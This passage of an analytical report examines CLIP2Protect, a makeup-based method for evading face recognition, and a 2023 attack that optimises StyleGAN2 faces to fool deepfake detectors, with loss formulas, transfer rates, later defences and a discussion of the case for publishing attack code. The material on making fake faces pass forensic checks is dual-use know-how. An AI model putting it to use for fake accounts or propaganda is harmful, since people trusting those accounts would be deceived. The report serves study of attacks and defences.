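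Some evidence suggests that more accurate face recognition models identify people despite the makeup more often. In Fan and colleagues' tests, MagFace was the most accurate of the four models on unprotected photos, and it also identified the most photos protected by CLIP2Protect. On FaceScrub with a fixed gallery, it identified 33.8% of them, while the other three models each identified less than 5%. On CelebA-HQ the differences were much smaller. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but a user who relies on results against weaker models may get less protection than they expect.

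The four models in CLIP2Protect's tests date from 2016 to 2019. When Parlayıcı and colleagues tried their standard noise attack on three more recent models, only 1.9% of photos evaded recognition with alignment. Makeup may well keep working longer than noise, but nobody has published the same test for CLIP2Protect.

### How CLIP2Protect compares with newer methods

CLIP2Protect's rank among makeup methods depends on whether one measures impersonation or dodging. *DiffAM*, whose published results are for impersonation, reports a gain of 12.98% over the best earlier methods against unseen models. But CLIP2Protect outperformed DiffAM in Fan and colleagues' dodging tests. With a fixed gallery and an unprotected starting photo, the tracker identified fewer of CLIP2Protect's photos than of DiffAM's in 15 of 16 combinations of dataset and model. On FaceScrub with MobileFace, for example, it identified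 2.5% of CLIP2Protect's photos and 14.5% of DiffAM's.

CLIP2Protect also beat AMT-GAN and Adv-Makeup in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception each time was MagFace on PubFig, where CLIP2Protect did worse than all three of the other makeup methods. The original paper had compared its dodging only with that of noise methods. Against a tracker with a fixed gallery, CLIP2Protect was still the strongest of these four makeup methods at dodging, which is what users most need. Against a growing gallery, all four fail, so the differences between them hardly matter.

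Comparisons across papers are much less reliable. Parlayıcı and colleagues point to two papers that report impersonation rates for AMT-GAN on the same dataset, with the same four thresholds. For the IR152 model, one reports 35.1% and the other 12.1%. The rates differ by an average of 15.3 percentage points across the four research models, and neither paper explains the choice that causes the difference.

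Newer work also tests protection in different ways, so comparing its rates with CLIP2Protect's 64.9% would mean little. The code that Salar and colleagues released with their 2025 method tests impersonation on box crops but dodging on whole photos. The evaluation of *Protego*, a method from 2026, measures how many of a person's photos a search retrieves and uses no threshold.

Some successors change the design instead of trying to raise the same score. In MASQUE, Kwon and Zhang use a diffusion model and text prompts to apply makeup to selected parts of the face, with no target person. This removes the shared target that seems to help DynTracker, though a common makeup style might still leave a recognisable pattern. *Machine Pareidolia* edits facial expressions instead of adding makeup, and describes hiding adversarial changes in CLIP-guided edits as an "open challenge".

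### The team's own next steps

The team's 2024 follow-up, *Makeup-Guided Facial Privacy Protection*, uses neither StyleGAN2 nor text prompts. The researchers give bias in the training data as a main reason. Large makeup datasets are hard to obtain and contain mostly women's faces, so a method trained on them may protect men less well. CLIP2Protect needs no makeup dataset, but the researchers acknowledge that it can inherit biases from its generator, StyleGAN2.

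The new method, called Deep Facial Privacy Prior, starts with an image-generating network with random weights and adjusts them separately for each photo. This can work without a collection of example faces because the network's structure makes it produce smooth, coherent images more readily than random noise. The user supplies a reference photo of the desired makeup, and the method matches corresponding regions of the two faces so that lipstick goes on the lips.

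Three losses guide the adjustment. One preserves the structure of the user's face, another copies the colours of the makeup region by region, and the adversarial loss again moves the photo towards a target identity and away from the user's. Only the part that generates the picture is untrained. The method still relies on training data because the networks that extract features from the two photos were trained on ImageNet, a general image collection.

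Protecting each video frame from scratch would be slow, so Shamshad and colleagues start each frame with the weights from an earlier one. This makes the process about ten times as efficient and, they report, doesn't weaken the protection. They also report that CLIP2Protect protects better than earlier methods against face verification and identification, and that it works against commercial services.

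The method still uses a target, so it may share CLIP2Protect's weakness against a growing gallery, though Fan and colleagues didn't test the method. Video could make that weakness worse, because a short clip contains hundreds of pictures of the same person and a tracker needs only one recognisable frame to start collecting the others.

The US patent application for the text-guided method, by Shamshad and colleagues, appeared on 11 December 2025, which shows that they still see a possible use for it outside the laboratory.

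## Generated faces that detectors take for real, and the dual-use question

The second paper from 2023 uses the same kind of search to fool forensic classifiers, but starts from a random face instead of a user's photo. In 2020, Carlini and Farid's *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* had already shown that such classifiers are easy to fool. It attacked a classifier by Wang and colleagues that detects images from many generators. One example was a StyleGAN2 portrait of Andrew Walz, a candidate for the US Congress whom a 17-year-old student had invented and whose account Twitter had verified. The classifier rated the portrait 87% fake. After Carlini and Farid added noise too faint to see, it rated the portrait 99% real.

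Carlini and Farid measure performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random fake a higher "fake" score than a random real photo. Guessing gives 0.5, and this classifier started at about 0.95. With full access to the classifier, they lowered its AUC to 0.0005 by changing pixels by at most one brightness step out of 255, so it ranked nearly every fake as more real than the genuine photos. Without access, they trained a weaker surrogate classifier, and fakes altered to fool the surrogate still lowered the original classifier's AUC to 0.22.

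Another of their attacks changed StyleGAN's inputs instead of the image's pixels, using one setting of the fine-detail inputs for every face. *Exploring Adversarial Fake Images on Face Manifold* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) ran a separate search for each face and cut the accuracy of two classifiers from over 90% to below 1%. Faces optimised against one classifier also lowered the other's accuracy from 93%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far, giving 50% in the text and 5% in the table. The search could also change a face's hair, beard or apparent gender, and the attacker could not control these changes.

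### Choosing the face

Shamshad and colleagues let the attacker control how the fake face looks, either by describing it in words, such as "professor with white hair", or by supplying a reference photo whose pose, expression or colouring the fake should copy. They argue that attackers need this control to aim propaganda at particular ethnic or age groups, and that forensic researchers should therefore study it.

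The search lowers a weighted sum of three quantities:

L = L_match + λ₁ · ‖w − w₀‖² + λ₂ · L_real

L_match measures how far the face is from the request. If the request is a text, L_match is the distance between the face and the text in CLIP's space. If it is a reference photo, L_match is the distance between the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the two pictures. The attacker decides which features to copy by choosing which StyleGAN2 layers may change.

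The second term keeps the latent code w near its starting point w₀. If its weight λ₁ is too high, the face never gets the white hair, and if λ₁ is too low, the image has visible flaws. L_real is large when the forensic classifier labels the face fake and small when it labels the face real. The search can also adjust StyleGAN2's noise inputs, which supply small random details.

CLIP2Protect's objective has the same structure as that of the attack on fake-face detectors, but it targets face recognition models instead of a forensic classifier. The detector attack uses a simpler text comparison than CLIP2Protect's comparison of directions, because its generated faces belong to no real person and changes to the whole picture hardly matter.

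With full access to the classifiers, optimising the code and the noise together fooled all five tested classifiers 100% of the time. Optimising the code alone fooled four of them 100% of the time and the fifth, by Wang and colleagues, about 90% of the time. These figures are less impressive than they look because the photo-guided search normally continues until it fools the classifier. Ordinary noise attacks also succeeded 86% to 100% of the time.

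The method's advantage is image quality. Its FID (lower is better) was 26.4 with a reference photo and 31.9 with text, compared with 38.2 and 49.5 for the two noise attacks. Viewers rated the faces 9.1 out of 10 on average for matching the reference photo and 8.5 for matching the text.

### Practising on a held-out classifier

To keep the face from overfitting to the surrogates, Shamshad and colleagues use meta-learning. At each step, the method sets one surrogate aside and uses the others to work out a trial change to the face. It then tests how well the changed face evades the surrogate it set aside. The actual step depends on both results, so it favours changes that also work on a model that wasn't used to find them. The next step sets aside a different surrogate.

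For the test, the researchers kept each of five classifiers out of the search in turn and compared meta-learning with a plain ensemble, which uses all the surrogates at once:

| Classifier kept out | Attack success rate, plain ensemble | Attack success rate, meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | 32% | 37% |
| DenseNet-121 | 54% | 64% |
| EfficientNet | 46% | 55% |
| Xception | 11% | 14% |
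| Average | 30.8% | 36.4% |

Meta-learning helps most where the plain ensemble already does fairly well. Against ResNet-18 and Xception, the gain is small enough that it could be chance, and nearly nine in ten faces still fail to pass as real.

Even these rates may overstate the attack's success, because Shamshad and colleagues trained all five classifiers themselves on the same real photos and StyleGAN2 faces. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) later tested noise attacks on 60 detectors. When surrogate and target had the same training data, transfer was 19 percentage points higher for one attack and 3 points higher for another. The transfer test in the 2023 paper didn't include the paper's only detector from another team, the classifier by Wang and colleagues.

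### What viewers noticed

People usually mistook the generated faces for real, but the abstract overstates this by calling them "undetectable by humans". In the paper's tests, participants labelled 72% of the photo-guided faces and 69% of the text-guided ones as real, compared with 81% of unaltered StyleGAN2 faces. The attack therefore makes the fakes somewhat easier to spot.

The participants also saw genuine photos, but the paper doesn't report how many of those they labelled real. A rate around 80% would mean they could barely tell ordinary StyleGAN2 faces from photographs, while a rate close to 100% would mean they could to some extent. The text-guided test used only 25 generated faces, so its result is a rough estimate.

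### Detectors since 2023

Attackers with full access to a detector still succeed almost every time. Mamede and colleagues' two attacks fooled their detectors in more than 99% of cases on average. Some newer detectors rebuild an image with a generative model and measure how much the copy differs from the original. In *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026), noise attacks lowered the accuracy of three such detectors to nearly 0%, including on images from the newer generator FLUX.

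When attackers have no access to the target detector, their success depends heavily on the surrogate, the detector they use to build the attack. In Mamede and colleagues' tests, an attack built on one detector fooled another only 7% or 20% of the time on average, depending on the type of attack. The researchers then made many versions of each fake, using surrogates that differed from the target in design and at least partly in training data. In 64% of cases, at least one version fooled the target. This figure is an upper bound, since an attacker would have to find out which version works, but it shows that a detector can pass a test with one surrogate and still be easy to fool.

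In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) optimised noise against seven detectors at once and tested it on five recent detectors from other teams, all of which performed worse. At a fairly strong noise level, the AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.34 for one detector and from 0.78 to 0.60 for another. The researchers altered the real photos as well as the fakes, which lowers the AUC more than attacking the fakes alone would. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) used much fainter noise on faces from FLUX.1 for a 2026 contest. Of these faces, 90% got past the organisers' detectors and 57.6% got past those of other teams.

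All of these attacks add noise. The test closest to the 2023 method is in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, 2026), which used StyleGAN2 faces from *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection* (2024). The 2024 paper steered the faces with text and optimised them against surrogate models without adding noise.

D³, the best of seven detectors from 2024 and 2025, had an accuracy of 79% to 86% on faces optimised against three surrogates. Its accuracy was only 81% on ordinary fakes from the same collection, so the attack made little difference. The other six scored between 49% and 66% on a further set, where guessing would give 50%. Shahjahan and colleagues count that set as adversarial, but the 2024 paper divides it into training, validation and test images, as one would to train a surrogate. The set may therefore consist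 of ordinary fakes, in which case these six detectors fail even without an attack.

Shahjahan and colleagues also propose a defence based on the regular patterns that generators leave in the pixels when they enlarge a picture from a low resolution. The defence adds statistics that are sensitive to rare, extreme values in those patterns. It raised D³'s accuracy on the three adversarial sets to between 91% and 95%, but the improved version had trained on ordinary fakes from the same collection, which probably accounts for part of the gain. When the researchers adapted the attack to the new statistics in a preliminary experiment, the share of fakes caught by another of their improved detectors fell by about 30%.

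The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial images to the training set. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) reported that this works well on faces like those in the training set, where one version cut the success rate of attacks from other models from 68.7% to 14.4%. On a different collection of faces, the same version cut the rate only from 55.8% to 54.1%, and another version raised it to 66.0%.

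Defences have improved, but mainly against the attacks and images their developers had in mind. Part of the reason may be that researchers have done little work on robustness compared with the number of new detectors they propose, an imbalance described in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026).

### Would a detector flag a CLIP2Protect photo?

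A fake-face detector would probably flag a photo protected with CLIP2Protect, although this is an inference from how the methods work and not a test result. The photo shows a real person, but StyleGAN2 has redrawn every pixel. Shahjahan and colleagues argue that traces of upsampling survive even when an attacker changes the generator's weights, because the generator's structure stays the same. CLIP2Protect also changes the weights and keeps the structure, and nothing in its objective rewards a photo for looking real to a forensic classifier.

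Detectors might not flag photos protected by CLIP2Protect, because it fits the generator closely to one real photo, which might weaken the traces of generation, and many detectors miss StyleGAN2 faces anyway. If detectors do flag these photos, a genuine user could look like a fake account. Carlini and Farid mention that social networks and dating sites might reject or label synthetic portraits. A tracker could also use a detector to pick out the protected photos and examine them more closely.

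The obvious remedy would be to add a term that makes the photo pass as real, which the forensic paper provides. In one of that paper's examples, the search adds red lipstick to a generated face, preserves its identity and fools the classifier. A privacy tool with this term would hide its users better, but it would also remove a sign that software had altered the picture.

### Who gains and who is harmed

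In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey that lists CLIP2Protect among its examples, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe protection as an attack with the roles reversed. To prevent unauthorised use, the owner of a photo deliberately makes a model fail. The same technique can therefore serve for protection or attack, but owning the photo doesn't guarantee that the use is harmless. A scammer who owns a portrait of himself could use CLIP2Protect to keep a new account from being matched to one that a platform has banned.

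Shamshad and colleagues stress in the forensic paper that "our goal is not to circumvent a face recognition system". CLIP2Protect does aim to circumvent one, but the papers don't conflict, because the quoted statement defines the forensic task, in which the fake has to pass as a photograph and it doesn't matter whom it resembles. The statement isn't a moral objection to evading face recognition.

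The benefits and harms differ more than the methods do. CLIP2Protect's users gain some privacy from strangers who search for them. Some of the harm falls on people with a good reason to search, such as investigators looking for a missing person, and some falls on the target, the person the altered photo impersonates. If the photo matches the target, a search for the target may turn up the user's pictures, and a search for the user may lead to the target's name. The target, who never agreed to this, could then be suspected of something the user did. Using generated faces as targets, as Yang and colleagues suggest, would avoid most of that harm.

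The forensic attack does not deliberately copy any real person's identity. It directly benefits people who run fake accounts and harms those who trust the accounts, especially the groups the faces were chosen to win over. Detector developers may benefit later if they learn from the attack.

The same success rate also helps a forger more than someone who wants privacy. Carlini and Farid point out that if a detector catches 90% of ordinary fakes, a forger needs ten attempts on average to get one through. At the 36.4% transfer rate, the average would be fewer than three, assuming that each attempt is independent. Someone who wants privacy needs every photo to escape a match. With CLIP2Protect's average dodging rate of about 80% in verification, and the same assumption, a user with ten photos would avoid a match on all of them only about 11% of the time.

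The deceiver also has an advantage in timing. Carlini and Farid expect defenders to catch up over months or years. A post on social media has most of its effect within hours, but a protected photo has to stay protected for years.

### The case for and against publishing

In a statement on societal impact, Shamshad and colleagues concede that their attack can help malicious people in the short run. They add that such threats may emerge anyway, and that work like theirs will lead to more robust classifiers in the long run. Carlini and Farid also argue for publishing because a weak detector can do more harm than none. A fake profile picture becomes more credible if it passes a platform's check.

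There is some evidence that published attacks help defenders. Shahjahan and colleagues could test their defence because another team had released its adversarial faces. But the 2023 paper tests no defence, so it helps defenders less than it could have. The researchers could have retrained their classifiers on some of the adversarial faces and checked whether the attack still worked. The promised benefit therefore depends on others doing this work, and the results since then suggest that the work is slow and only partly successful.

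The case against publication is stronger for the code than for the findings. Shamshad and colleagues released their code, while Carlini and Farid withheld theirs to make misuse at least marginally harder. Carlini and Farid also argue that even a beatable detector is useful because it stops people with little skill, such as the student who invented Andrew Walz. Ready-made code that takes a plain sentence as input helps those people. Eddoubi and colleagues and Mamede and colleagues released large collections of adversarial images, which let developers test a detector without first building an attack. Shamshad and colleagues could similarly have warned the field by releasing the paper and a set of test faces, and shared the generator code only with researchers who asked for it.
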